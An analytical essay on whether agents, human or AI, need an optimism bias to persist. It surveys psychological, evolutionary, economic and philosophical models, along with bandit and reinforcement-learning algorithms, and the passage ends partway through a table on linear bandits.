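# Whether agents need an optimism bias, and what the answer implies for AI

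## What the claim is and what it would take to establish it

Optimism bias is the tendency to give good outcomes a higher probability, or bad outcomes a lower one, than the evidence warrants. A student who expects a top grade after a year of middling ones has it, and so does a driver who underestimates their own risk of a crash. For much of the twentieth century, writers on mental health regarded such errors as a weakness and an accurate view of oneself as a sign of health. Since the late 1980s, many psychologists have instead held that healthy people overrate themselves and their prospects, that depressed people judge both more accurately, and that the error helps keep people acting.

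If this is right, accurate self-assessment conflicts with persistence, meaning continued effort on a task after difficulty or failure. The conflict might hold for any agent, meaning any person, animal or AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. If so, AI systems that learn to pursue goals might come to overrate themselves too.

### Taylor and Brown's thesis

The modern form of the claim comes from the psychologists Taylor and Brown (1988), who argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* that most healthy people have three "positive illusions": an inflated view of themselves, an exaggerated belief in their control over events, and unrealistic optimism about their future. By "illusion" they meant a lasting pattern of error in one direction. According to Replication Index, a blog critical of the article, it has been cited 4,366 times, which makes it one of the most cited articles in social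 psychology.

Taylor and Brown took the usual criteria of mental health and removed accurate self-perception, since keeping it would have settled the question by definition. They then asked whether the illusions served the remaining criteria: contentment, care for others, and creative and productive work. The last is the one that matters for a theory of agency. They argued that people who expect to succeed try harder and for longer, which makes success more likely, and that success in turn leads them to expect more of it. They granted that some of these efforts will fail, but held that "ultimately these illusions will pay off more often than will lack of persistence".

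That comparison is between a deluded person who keeps going and a person who gives up. It omits the person who sees the odds correctly and keeps going anyway. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a person can exist and how well they do.

In the article, Taylor and Brown described the evidence for several of their connections as sparse or largely correlational. They also listed ways the illusions could hurt: people might choose careers that don't suit them, persevere at things they cannot control, or fail to prepare for a flood. They narrowed the thesis further in a reply to critics, *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (Taylor and Brown, 1994), saying that they meant only moderate illusions. By an illusion of control, they meant overrating the control one partly has, which is milder than the strict sense of believing that one's actions influence an outcome they do not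 influence. They also denied ever having said that illusions are necessary for mental health, calling that "a point that has yet to be proven or refuted".

Taylor came close to the strongest version of the claim in a 1989 book, writing that effective functioning "appears to depend upon" positive illusions, so it is easy to see why readers took that version away. Baumeister (1989) more mildly proposed an "optimal margin of illusion", within which people see things as slightly better than they are and gain the good mood without the danger of acting on badly false assumptions. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti doubts that the size of the distortion is what matters. In *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (2018), she argues that even large idealisations can help people reach their goals, provided they support the sense of being a competent agent whose goals are desirable and achievable.

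### What counts as optimism bias

Hoping for a good outcome does not count as an optimism bias. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, give the example of a woman called Mary, who may believe, desire or hope that she won't get a divorce. Only the belief commits her to its being true, so only the belief can be too optimistic. The philosopher Owen Flanagan has suggested that people in the illusion studies are expressing hopes, or "can do" attitudes. If he is right, the thesis is much less surprising, since few people ever doubted that hope can be good for you. Jefferson and colleagues answer that people act on these statements as they act on beliefs. For instance, they go without health insurance because they assume they will stay well. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that some of this evidence is anecdotal. It makes it hard to treat every optimistic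 answer as a hope, but some answers may still be hopes.

Cheerfulness is also different from an optimism bias. Psychologists measure dispositional optimism, a personality trait, by asking people whether they agree with statements such as that they usually expect the best in uncertain times. Nobody can check such an answer against an outcome. If people who score high cope better with illness, a cheerful outlook may be good for them, but it doesn't follow that inaccurate expectations are.

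High confidence is not a bias when it is accurate. A surgeon who gives an operation a 95% chance of success, and whose operations of that kind succeed 95% of the time, is confident and correct. Arguments for useful illusions often overlook this. Taylor and Brown cite work showing that people with high expectations try harder, which doesn't by itself show that the expectations were too high. In one case they note in passing that the more persistent people also had more realistic aspirations.

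Optimism can also be absolute or comparative. Absolute optimism is error against an objective standard, such as an actuarial risk or the grade a student ends up with. Comparative optimism is thinking oneself better placed than similar people. A woman can overestimate her risk of breast cancer and still wrongly believe that it is lower than other women's. Comparative studies usually look for error in the group as a whole, as when 70% of people think they are less likely than average to divorce. Some of them must be wrong if "average" means the median, but not if it means the mean. If nine people each run a 1% risk of a disease and a tenth runs a 91% risk, the mean risk is 10%, and nine of the ten are right to say that theirs is below it.

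A good outcome does not make an inaccurate probability estimate correct. Someone who thinks a fair die has a one in two chance of landing on six is wrong even if it lands on six. Jefferson and colleagues extend this to beliefs that help to make themselves true. A man whose risk of a heart attack is 60% might believe it is 30%. If his optimism lowers his stress and brings the risk down to 50%, the belief has helped him but is still too optimistic.

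### Three kinds of overconfidence

People have used the word "overconfidence" for at least three different mistakes, which Moore and Healy separate in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* using a ten-question quiz. A student who got three answers right but thinks he got five has *overestimated* himself. A student who thinks hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has *overplaced* herself. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's belief is accurate, as when someone is 90% certain of each range he gives for figures like the length of the Nile, but only half the ranges contain the true figure.

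Researchers have often treated these as one trait. Moore and Healy show why that misleads: on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own score while ranking themselves too low against others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. They can derive the pattern without assuming any wish to look good. Suppose a quiz taker expected to score 5 out of 10, and comes out of the quiz with a gut feeling about her score that is right on average but noisy. A sensible estimate mixes the two:

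estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × gut feeling

where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the noise. Take *w* as one half. If her true score is 3, her estimate will average 4, and she has overestimated herself. She knows even less about the other students, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, say 4.5, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. Had she scored 7, she would have guessed 6 on average and underestimated herself. Overestimation on hard tasks, then, is not enough to show a bias in how someone reasons, let alone one that exists because it motivates.

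### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that states probabilities is overconfident when its average stated probability of success exceeds its actual success rate, and the difference measures its overconfidence. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives tasks a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail, whatever their average level. An agent can have either without the other. Suppose Ines and Omar each forecast their success on the same ten tasks and get the same results.

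| Tasks | Result | Ines's forecast for each | Omar's forecast for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | all succeed | 50% | 90% |
| 6 to 10 | all fail | 50% | 70% |
| Average over all ten | 50% succeed | 50% | 80% |

Ines has perfect calibration and no discrimination at all. Omar is overconfident by 30 percentage points, yet his numbers sort the tasks perfectly. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, can't tell them apart. It averages the squared gap between each forecast and its result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and both of them score 0.25. Meteorologists therefore split the score into parts:

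Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The last part depends only on how varied the results are, and here it is 0.25. Ines gets 0 − 0 + 0.25 and Omar gets 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. The weather-forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert, who call the two properties reliability and resolution, point out that a statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve discrimination. With a long enough record of Omar's forecasts, anyone could learn to read his 90% as a yes and his 70% as a no. Ines's forecasts can't be corrected this way because they contain no information about which tasks will succeed. If the two had time for only five of the tasks, Omar would know which to drop. An agent that overrates itself on every task may still spend its effort on the right ones, so a finding of overconfidence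 is weaker evidence of how well an agent will act than it seems.

### From common to necessary

Four claims about optimism bias tend to run together, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest is that the bias is *common*. So are back pain and procrastination, and nobody infers that people need them.

A stronger claim is that the bias is *useful*, meaning that agents do better in some respect with it than without it. Some evolutionary psychologists defend a version of this claim, which they call error management. Jefferson, who criticises the theory, explains that on this view erring towards overconfidence can help an agent when success would bring a large benefit and failure would do little harm.

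But with stakes like those, an agent who knows the true odds already has good reason to try. If a prize is worth 100 and an attempt costs 5, any chance above 5% justifies the attempt, so the agent doesn't need to believe the chance is 50%. Optimism helps only if the agent weighs stakes badly, dreads failure, or can't make itself start. In an agent without any of these other flaws, optimism just produces bad bets.

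The strongest claim is that the bias is *functionally necessary*, meaning that no accurate agent could act as well by other means. Only this claim would force a choice between agents that know their limits and agents that get things done. If optimism merely makes up for a flaw, one could try to remove the flaw instead.

### The argument in five links

Laid out in full, the case for necessity, and for its extension to AI, has five links. It fails if any of them does.

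1. **People are optimistic about themselves.** The evidence here compares forecasts with outcomes or with known risks. Another method looks for asymmetric updating, which is revising a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news. It has the advantage of working on single individuals, but the experimenter has to know what counts as good news. Suppose John puts the general risk of a heart attack at 25% and his own at 35%, and then learns that the general risk is 30%. The figure is lower than his estimate for himself, so it looks welcome. For John it is bad news.

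2. **Those without the bias act less.** This calls for comparisons between people, and depressed people are the obvious candidates, because inactivity is one of the chief symptoms of depression. The hypothesis of depressive realism, which grew out of an experiment on how much control students thought they had over a light, holds that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than people who are not depressed. If they in fact judge less accurately (depressive distortion), they stop being examples of accurate agents who fail to act. Taylor and Brown wrote in 1994 that the question was not critical to their thesis, since they were concerned with whether healthy people are biased. That is fair enough for a claim about healthy people. An argument for necessity can't set the matter aside so easily, because it needs accurate agents who do worse.

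3. **The optimism causes the action.** Success makes people confident, and depression may lower both energy and expectations, so a correlation settles little. The best evidence comes from experiments that raise some people's expectations at random and then measure effort and results. Studies that follow people over time can help if they also measure ability. Otherwise they may credit to illusion what people achieved by being good at the task and knowing it.

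4. **Nothing else could do the same work.** Formal models and algorithms matter most here, because one accurate agent that acts as well as an optimistic one is enough to refute the link in principle. Human evidence bears on a narrower question, whether people have substitutes available. Bortolotti names several candidates, among them hardiness (treating difficulties as challenges to grow from), preparedness for setbacks, and self-affirmation, in which people recall something they are proud of before making a decision. A person can recall a real achievement without believing anything false.

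5. **Training puts AI agents in the same position.** Many AI agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by reward become more likely. If giving up never earns a reward, training might favour a self-model (the agent's representation of its own abilities and prospects, as shown in its forecasts and choices) that is too rosy. It might equally produce an agent that keeps working whatever it forecasts. Showing that AI models are overconfident would therefore not be enough. One would want to compare the same model's forecasts before and after such training, and then to correct the forecasts and see whether the agent gives up sooner on tasks it could have finished.

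## Economic, evolutionary and philosophical models of useful false beliefs

Economists and biologists have built several models in which a false belief leaves an agent better off than a true one. Because every assumption about the agent is explicit in a model, readers can see which flaw or limit, if any, optimism makes up for.

### Biased beliefs and shifted thresholds

Manufacturers accept many false alarms from smoke detectors because a detector that goes off when someone burns toast is far less harmful than one that stays silent in a fire. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply the same reasoning to the mind. They argue that where one kind of error has done more harm than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection will have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. This is the principle behind error management. Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021),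 in *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, give courtship as an example. For a man in the evolutionary past, overlooking a woman's interest was a worse mistake than making a wasted approach, and men today tend to see more interest than there is.

But a smoke detector doesn't believe anything. It just has a low threshold. Suppose that acting brings a benefit *B* if the fire (or the opportunity) is real, and costs *C* if it isn't. An agent who thinks it real with probability *p* should act when

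*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 99 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1%. A householder who checks the kitchen at every smoke alarm, believing each time that the cause is almost certainly toast, makes many needless trips but holds no false belief.

If an agent faces only one kind of choice, an observer can't tell a biased belief from a shifted threshold for acting. An agent who doubles every probability and acts above 20% makes the same choices as one who gets the probabilities right and acts above 10%. The difference appears when the same belief guides a second decision. A man who believes there is a 60% chance that a colleague likes him, when the true chance is 20%, may lose nothing by asking her out for coffee. He loses a good deal if he also turns down a job in another city to stay near her. Someone who knew the chance was 20% could ask her out and still take the job.

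McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The subtleties of error management* that if the bias lies only in behaviour, error management theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account in which an agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They say the theory adds something new only if one assumes limits on people's capacity to form the beliefs that the evidence supports. Evolution might then have produced bold or cautious behaviour by distorting beliefs.

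*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) defends evolved biases of this kind. It points out that organisms should avoid risks when food is plentiful, but not always when they are starving. But a starving organism doesn't need a false belief to take the right risk. A bird that will die tonight unless it finds ten seeds should leave a bush with eight seeds for one with a 50% chance of holding sixteen, even if it knows the odds exactly.

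Error management theory also has trouble explaining who is optimistic about what. Gassen and colleagues cite Jefferson's objection that optimism can make people complacent, because they expect the good result whether or not they act. In their own study of 492 people in Texas, those at higher clinical risk of severe COVID-19 thought themselves less likely to catch the virus, and they did not generally behave more cautiously during the shelter-in-place order. If the bias exists to avoid the more harmful error, it should be weakest in the people who have the most to lose by overlooking the threat. Gassen and colleagues suggest that caution may also be a greater burden for such people, which could rescue the theory if someone measured that burden.

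### Contests over a prize

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, made the evolutionary argument precise. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it for nothing. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger takes the resource. An individual's expected payoff is therefore

P(wins a fight) × (*r* − *c*) − P(loses a fight) × *c* + P(claims unopposed) × *r*

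Each individual misjudges its rival's strength by ε, upwards or downwards with equal probability. It also adds a fixed amount *k* to its estimate of its own strength, so a positive *k* is overconfidence. It claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival.

Johnson and Fowler's model favors overconfidence when *r*/*c* is high and underconfidence when it is low. Above 3/2, everyone ends up overconfident, by exactly the size of the misreading. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. In between, the two types can coexist, and an accurate population can persist only if the misreadings are small. If the misreadings instead vary in size along a bell curve, overconfidence wins above a ratio of about 0.7, underconfidence wins below it, and accuracy is stable only at that ratio. The threshold drops to about 0.45 if winning a fight costs a fifth of what losing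 costs.

Overconfidence helps here because individuals claim the prize only when they think they would win, a rule that ignores the prize's value and the chance that the rival will back off. Suppose that *r* is 2, *c* is 1, and all the rivals are overconfident by ε. An individual that judges its own strength accurately meets a rival that looks stronger by less than ε. Since its reading of the rival's strength is off by ε in one direction or the other, the rival is really either a little weaker or much stronger.

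- A slightly weaker rival contests the prize only half the time, and then loses. The claim is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average.
- A much stronger rival always contests it and wins. The claim costs 1.

If the two cases are equally likely, claiming brings 0.25 on average and walking away brings nothing. (Small gaps in strength are more common than large ones in the model, so the actual average is higher.) With equal odds, claiming is better on average than walking away whenever *r*/*c* exceeds 3/2, which is also the threshold above which overconfidence takes over.

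An individual that did this calculation would claim the resource without overestimating its strength. The model includes no such individual, because all the competitors follow the same claiming rule and differ only in *k*. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge in a supplement that overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated the expected payoff, and suggest that evolution favoured this short cut because it took fewer resources or was faster. That is plausible for many animals, but it makes overconfidence a substitute for calculating the payoff.

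False beliefs could have a further benefit if rivals could see them, but in this model they can't. Robert Trivers, whom Johnson and Fowler quote, thinks self-deception evolved for "hiding the truth from yourself to hide it more deeply from others". His argument requires an agent that gives away its real opinion of itself, as poor liars do. A good poker player, by contrast, can look confident while knowing that the hand is weak. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) treats bluffing, which is outward, and overconfidence, which is an inner belief, as separate traits. In its model, bluffing brings a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence can harm whoever has it.

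### The best candidate for an adaptive false belief

The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a stricter test in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). They looked for false beliefs that had been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, not just useful by luck. The usefulness had to come from the belief itself, so a harmful by-product of a generally useful way of forming beliefs would not count. A belief would also not count if a policy of action, such as avoiding anything that looks like a snake, could bring the same benefit. This last condition excludes most of what error management theory explains.

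McKay and Dennett thought that positive illusions were the only candidates they surveyed that qualified as adaptive false beliefs. Their case rests on research like Taylor and Brown's. If an illusion about one's prospects directly reduces stress or gives one the energy to work, it provides a benefit that a rule for action would not. But their conclusion depends on evidence that the illusions cause these benefits.

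### Pleasure in looking forward

A false belief can also feel good. In the model in Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people enjoy looking forward to good things, and the more likely they think those things are, the more they enjoy it. Their beliefs settle at the level of optimism that gives the highest average well-being over a lifetime, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the results of acting on the beliefs.

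Some optimism is always better than none under these assumptions, because slightly wrong decisions are nearly as good as the best ones. Suppose that each percentage point of optimism adds 10 units of pleasure, while the loss from worse decisions equals the square of the number of points. Five points add 50 units of pleasure and cause a loss of 25, which gives the largest net gain. At ten points, the pleasure and the loss are both 100, so there is no net gain. In Brunnermeier and Parker's investment example, people buy assets that resemble lottery tickets, which lose money on average but offer a small chance of a fortune to look forward to.

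In their main model, Brunnermeier and Parker note, any change in behaviour that optimism causes lowers well-being. Optimism makes people's expectations more pleasant but their decisions worse, whereas Taylor and Brown thought that illusions improved what people got done. Brunnermeier and Parker's result also depends on people being unable to enjoy a daydream while planning on the real odds. Someone who can do both doesn't need the false belief, and an agent that gets no pleasure from anticipation has no use for it.

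### Present bias

Most defenders of useful optimism argue that it motivates people. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole trace optimism's value to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now.

Suppose a task takes effort worth 4 and has a 50% chance of bringing a later reward worth 10. The evening before, when the effort and the reward are both in the future, the task is worth doing because the expected reward of 5 exceeds the effort. By morning the effort is immediate, and an agent that discounts all later rewards by a factor of 0.7 values the expected reward at only 3.5, so it quits. It should take on any such task with a chance of success above 4/10, or 40%, but it takes on only those above 4/(0.7 × 10), or about 57%.

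The agent does better if it overrates its chances. Multiplying the probability by 1/0.7 exactly cancels the discount, so a probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.71. Overrating its chances by more than this creates a new problem.

| True chance of success | True worth, against a cost of 4 | Felt worth with an accurate belief | Felt worth if it inflates the chance by 1/0.7 | Felt worth if it doubles the chance |
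|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 (should accept) | 3.5 (quits) | 5 (accepts) | 7 (accepts) |
| 0.3 | 3 (should decline) | 2.1 (declines) | 3 (declines) | 4.2 (accepts) |

If the agent doubles its estimate of its chances, it also accepts a task worth only 3. An agent without present bias gains nothing from overestimating its chances by any amount. It already accepts every task with a chance of success above 40%, so overestimating can only add bad tasks.

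An agent with present bias could also get itself to start while judging the odds correctly. The evening before, it could give a friend a deposit of 1 that it loses if it doesn't start the first task. In the morning, starting feels like a loss of 0.5 and not starting would lose 1, so it starts. It would not make a deposit for the second task.

Bénabou and Tirole's own agents are rational and don't simply inflate their chances, but they can avoid finding things out. Suppose a writer's chance of success with the same task is equally likely to be 35%, 50% or 90%, and a friend offers to tell her which. If she refuses, she works on the average figure of 58%, which is just high enough for her to start, and she gains 1.83 on average. If she accepts, she will start only if the figure is 90%, and her average gain falls to 1.67. Refusing helps her without making her overconfident. Her 58% estimate discriminates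 less than the friend's figure would, but it is still calibrated, since writers in her position succeed 58% of the time.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can also selectively forget bad news. Because they know they do this, they trust their pleasant memories less, and someone who has had only good news can't be sure of it. When forgetting is easy enough, most people in the model still overestimate their ability, while a minority judge it accurately or underestimate it. Confidence doesn't always increase effort. A student who needs only a pass may coast if he believes he is brilliant, and he may do better by playing down his past successes.

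Simulated agents can learn the same sort of remedy by trial and error. Rosenberg and Eldar (2024), in *A computational account optimism and pessimism as means of self-control*, give an agent two ways of valuing a situation. It can work out the likely consequences, or it can use a cached value, which is an estimate stored from earlier experience that may no longer apply. For example, someone bullied in kindergarten may still dread being unpopular at the office, though nobody there will bully him. He then avoids small social risks that he knows are worth taking.

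The agent can't switch the cached values off, but it can bias its estimate of its own position, for instance its social or economic status. After each observation it updates the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

An agent can update asymmetrically by choosing a higher learning rate for pleasant surprises than for unpleasant ones. In one simulation, each additional unit of status was worth less than the one before, and agents that believed they had higher status were less averse to risk. These agents learned to favour good news, took more risks and did better. When each additional unit was worth more than the last, they learned to favour bad news. The optimism compensated for a misleading stored value, so an agent that could replace that value would not need the optimism.

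In a model by the economist Michael Waldman, described in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004), evolution preserves a flaw together with a bias that offsets it. Individuals who dislike effort leave more offspring if they are also overconfident. Accurate individuals who don't mind effort would leave the most, but if inheritance changes one trait at a time, losing only the dislike or only the overconfidence means leaving fewer. People could therefore depend on optimism even though a better-designed agent would not.

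### Confidence that raises performance

In the models so far, optimism can change what an agent attempts but not how well it performs. Compte and Postlewaite let it affect performance too. Their example is a lawyer who argues worse when she is anxious, and who is less anxious the more past successes she remembers. She attributes some of her defeats to freak circumstances and forgets them. They prove that some forgetting of this kind always leaves such an agent better off in the long run. A small amount improves her performance in every case she takes, and the only cases it adds are ones she should very narrowly have refused.

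To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that her chance of winning is 40% plus a fifth of her remembered success rate. A win is worth 100, and the cost of taking a case is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. She takes a case when its cost is below what she expects to gain.

| Lawyer | Remembered success rate | Chance she believes | True chance | Average gain per case offered |
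|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers every defeat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Forgets three defeats in seven | 67% | 67% | 53% | 13.3 |
| Forgets the same number, but forecasts accurately | 67% | 53% | 53% | 14.2 |
| Remembers no defeats | 100% | 100% | 60% | 10.0 |

A lawyer who forgets some of her defeats does better than one who remembers her record accurately, but one who forgets all her defeats does worse than either. The best of the four lawyers remembers her record too favorably but still chooses her cases by the true odds. Compte and Postlewaite make the same point about their basic model, in which the favorable memory is useful but the overconfidence that comes with it "has no instrumental value".

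They doubt that people can separate the two so neatly. A lawyer who tries to correct her forecast may remember the defeats that make her nervous. If her nerves depend directly on how likely she thinks she is to win, overestimating her chances does help her perform. This is a better argument for human optimism than any based on some errors being more harmful than others, since changing the threshold won't calm her nerves. It still assumes that people can't become calm in another way.

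Some of the evidence Compte and Postlewaite cite suggests that they can. In one experiment, Dutch volunteers reacted faster after watching highlights of their football team's 1988 European title and scenes with a puppy than others did after watching an execution. Watching these films wouldn't persuade anyone that they have fast reactions. Murad (2010) tested the theory on three mental tasks and found partial support for it, but could not conclude that confidence raised performance.

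### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

The philosopher and psychologist William James, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote at the head of their article, imagined a mountaineer who can escape only by a dangerous leap. James wrote that if you have faith that you can make it, "your feet are nerved to its accomplishment", but if you hesitate, you may fall. He concluded that in such cases it is reasonable to believe before the evidence is in, because the belief helps make itself true.

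Such a belief need not be optimistically biased. Suppose that climbers who give themselves a 20% chance jump half-heartedly and succeed 20% of the time, while those who give themselves 90% jump cleanly and succeed 90% of the time. Both groups are calibrated. A climber who could choose between the two beliefs should choose the more confident one, and would lose no accuracy by doing so. If he then gave himself 99% and still succeeded 90% of the time, he would be overconfident by nine percentage points.

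A belief is therefore biased if it differs from the chance of success that a person has while holding it. For the lawyer, only a belief of 50% matches the chance it produces. If she believed that her chance was 30%, and was as nervous as a lawyer who remembered winning 30% of her cases, she would win 46%. Raising her confidence to 50% would make her both more accurate and more successful. Above 50%, more confidence would still improve her performance but would make her belief less accurate. Only one belief is accurate because Compte and Postlewaite assume that confidence affects performance fairly weakly. If the effect were stronger, there could be several accurate beliefs, as there are for the climbers.

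A belief can be accurate and still be badly formed. Bortolotti holds that positive illusions are faulty because people form them by treating evidence one-sidedly, and that some of these beliefs turn out to be true. A climber who gives himself a 90% chance of making a leap has a reason for that estimate if he is confident because he knows that confident climbers usually make it. A climber who would say 90% no matter how wide the gap is may be right this time, but he can't tell which leaps to refuse.

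### Intention and grit

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. If intention requires that belief, every agent with a difficult goal has to expect success, and agency itself might seem to require optimism.

David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), argues that an intention is a kind of belief. When Ana decides to go for a walk, she comes to expect that she will, and because people like to act in ways that make sense to them, the expectation helps motivate her to go. Velleman doesn't think she is irrational to expect this without prior evidence, because whichever expectation she adopts will tend to come true. Some theories of planning, such as active inference, link expectation to action in a similar way.

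Donald Davidson's standard counterexample, from his essay *Intending* (1978), is a man who presses hard as he writes on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, hoping to make ten legible copies. He has no confidence that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he has made the ten copies intentionally. Defenders of the belief view can answer that he intends only to press hard, and that the ten copies are his goal. Either way, he can do everything the task requires without overrating his chances, because he needs no belief in success on Davidson's view, and on Velleman's he needs only a belief about his own effort, which the effort makes true.

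Long projects are a harder case, because people who undertake them often know that most such attempts fail. In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul point out that people often give up because they have lost confidence, and that rejections and injuries are real evidence of future failure. A novelist with ten rejection letters can't just dismiss them. But evidence seldom determines exactly how far her confidence should fall after each one, and Morton and Paul argue that someone pursuing a hard goal may reasonably demand more evidence than a bystander would before concluding that she will fail. They also think that many people who persevere resist bad news more than is reasonable, and that the reasonable amount of resistance depends partly on the setting in which a person usually acts.

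This leaves less room for a useful bias than it may seem to. If the novelist stays within what the evidence allows, her confidence is by definition not too high. If she goes beyond it, she might have been able to keep going without resisting the evidence. For example, she could decide at the outset to send the book to thirty publishers before reconsidering, and still lower her estimate of its chances with every rejection. That would again be a shifted threshold, this time for giving up. Experiments on persistence could test whether people can keep to such a plan once they think failure is likely.

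Bortolotti is less concerned with whether an optimistic belief is justified than with whether it keeps the believer going when it matters. One of her examples is romantic love. People tend to rate their partners more highly than the partners rate themselves, and in the short to medium term this idealisation predicts a satisfying relationship better than a realistic view does. However, one study of long-married couples found that those who saw each other more realistically were more satisfied. If what matters is whether a belief sustains motivation, as Bortolotti holds, then a realistic belief that did so would serve a couple just as well, and would also give them an accurate view of each other.

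## Optimism in learning and planning algorithms

Computer scientists have long built optimism into artificial agents, and they can usually build the same agents without it. Algorithms therefore test whether agents need optimism more directly than the evolutionary and economic models, which often didn't include an accurate agent that might have done just as well. Optimism can enter when an agent chooses what to try, when it learns from the results, and when it plans ahead.

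### Choosing what to try

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. If it always picks the option with the best average so far, bad luck can make it reject the best option permanently. For example, if the better of two options pays nothing on its first trial and the worse one pays something, the agent keeps picking the worse one and never learns that the other pays more on average.

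The upper-confidence-bound rule prevents this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, each option gets the score

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that option. The agent picks the option with the highest score. Say that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that after 100 rounds the agent has tried option X 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and option Y 10 times, with an average of 0.5. X scores 0.92 and Y scores 1.46, so the agent tries Y.

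If Y turns out to be good, the agent has found a better option. If not, Y's bonus shrinks with every trial, and the agent soon goes back to X. A neglected option's bonus rises slowly over time, so the agent never permanently stops trying any option. As a result, it loses little by exploring. With two options whose average payoffs differ by 0.1, and random variation in payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the long-run formula gives a total shortfall of about 276 after a million rounds, compared with 50,000 for picking at random. For ordinary bandits, no rule that does well on every such problem has a shortfall that grows more slowly in the long run.

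But the agent still estimates Y's payoff at 0.5. Y's score of 1.46 can't be a forecast, because it is higher than any payoff Y can give. The bonus reflects what the agent might gain by learning more about Y, and it works like a smoke detector's low threshold.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, lets an agent explore without any bonus. For each option, the agent keeps a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible average payoff given the results so far. In each round, it draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose option A has succeeded in six of ten tries and option B in one of two, and the agent began by treating all success rates as equally likely. It will pick B 38% of the time, because that is the probability it assigns to B being the better option. If A's record becomes 60 in 100 and B's 50 in 100,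 this probability falls to about 8%.

In Thompson sampling, the random draws for each option average out to the agent's estimate of its value, so the agent explores without overrating any option. The method performs very well in practice and has strong theoretical guarantees in ordinary bandit problems, so exploration in those problems doesn't require optimism.

### What optimism guarantees

In a bandit problem, the agent can always go back to an option it has neglected. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) covers environments in which the effect of an action can depend on everything that has happened before. The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments, one of which is the real one. In the simplest version, where nothing is random, the agent assumes it is in whichever listed environment would let it get the most reward, and follows the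 best plan for that environment until an observation contradicts the assumption. It then removes every environment that conflicts with the evidence and starts again with the most rewarding one left.

A finite list can produce only finitely many such surprises. After the last one, everything the agent sees fits its assumption, so it earns exactly the reward it expected. The agent has assumed the most rewarding environment still on the list, and the real environment is also still there, so it earns at least as much as any agent could in the real one. Sunehag and Hutter also prove a limit on how long this takes. With ten environments, rewards between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counting for 90% as much as the one before, there are at most 460 steps at which the agent falls more than 0.1 short of the best it could do.

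The final assumption can still be quite wrong about a room the agent never enters. But by then the agent is right about everything it does encounter, including its rewards, so it no longer overestimates how much reward it will get.

Sunehag and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent, which weighs each environment by its probability, has no such guarantee even with a finite list. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 1% chance that a second lever always gives 1; otherwise it always gives nothing. Compared with staying on the first lever, trying the second loses 0.5 if it is a dud and gains 5 in total if it works, with later rewards discounted as before. The Bayesian agent therefore never tries the second lever and misses the better one in one case out of a hundred, while the optimist tries it and always ends up with the right lever.

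If 1% is the right probability, though, the optimist gains 5 and loses 49.5 over a hundred such cases, so the Bayesian agent does better on average. The optimist's guarantee holds in every environment on the list, however improbable, but to get it an agent has to accept worse results in the probable ones.

The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current situation. An agent that optimistically assumes a bridge will hold, drives onto it and ends up in the river still counts as optimal if it then does as well as it can from there.

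A Bayesian agent can also explore more without becoming optimistic. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) considers the much larger class of all computable environments. No Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is guaranteed to eventually act optimally throughout this class, even by a weak standard that lets it keep exploring at ever longer intervals. Adding an exploration component solves the problem in deterministic environments, at least for some ways of discounting the future, although no computer could run the resulting agent. The component can resemble the upper-confidence-bound rule or simpler methods that make the agent explore occasionally, whatever it expects to find.

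### When optimism explores badly

An optimistic agent only tries options that might turn out to be the best. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) show what such an agent can miss in linear bandits, where options share features, so trying one gives information about others. The example below is one of theirs with particular numbers filled in. The agent knows the formulas but not the values of *a* and *b*.

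| Option | Formula for average payoff | Actual payoff, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 1 |
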